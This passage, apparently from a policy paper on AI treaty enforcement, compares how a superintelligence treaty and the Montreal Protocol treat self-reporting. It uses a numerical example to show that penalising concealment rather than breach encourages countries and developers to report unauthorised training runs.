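The ministry might also discover the run before anyone abroad does. Under the superintelligence treaty, the ministry would have to report the run and halt it if it was still going, and the run could resume only with approval. But the clause does not provide for lighter treatment of a country that comes forward, and the report would be evidence of an unauthorised run. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, admitting a problem is a normal way to open a case and often leads to help.

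An invented example shows how this difference could affect a country's decision to report a run. Suppose the country loses 4 units through extra inspections and lost work if it reports the run, and 20 if it hides the run and others find out. It then loses less on average by reporting whenever the chance of discovery is above 4/20, or 20 per cent. A label that adds 8 to the loss in both cases raises the losses to 12 and 28, so the country should report only if the chance of discovery is above 12/28, or about 43 per cent. If the label falls only on countries that hide a run, the threshold drops to 4/28, or about 14 per cent.

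The same label can therefore discourage or encourage reporting, depending on whether it is applied for committing a breach or for concealing one. This matters for the Athens proposals too, because The Future Society expects incident reports to supply evidence for enforcing red lines. A developer will be slower to report an incident if it expects to lose its licence as a result.

If countries that confess are treated leniently, a government could let a laboratory finish a forbidden training run, keep what it had learned and then confess. Governments would be most tempted to do this when the model was most valuable, going by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument. Lighter treatment would therefore have to depend on reporting promptly and giving up the model, and a country that refused inspectors after confessing would no longer qualify.
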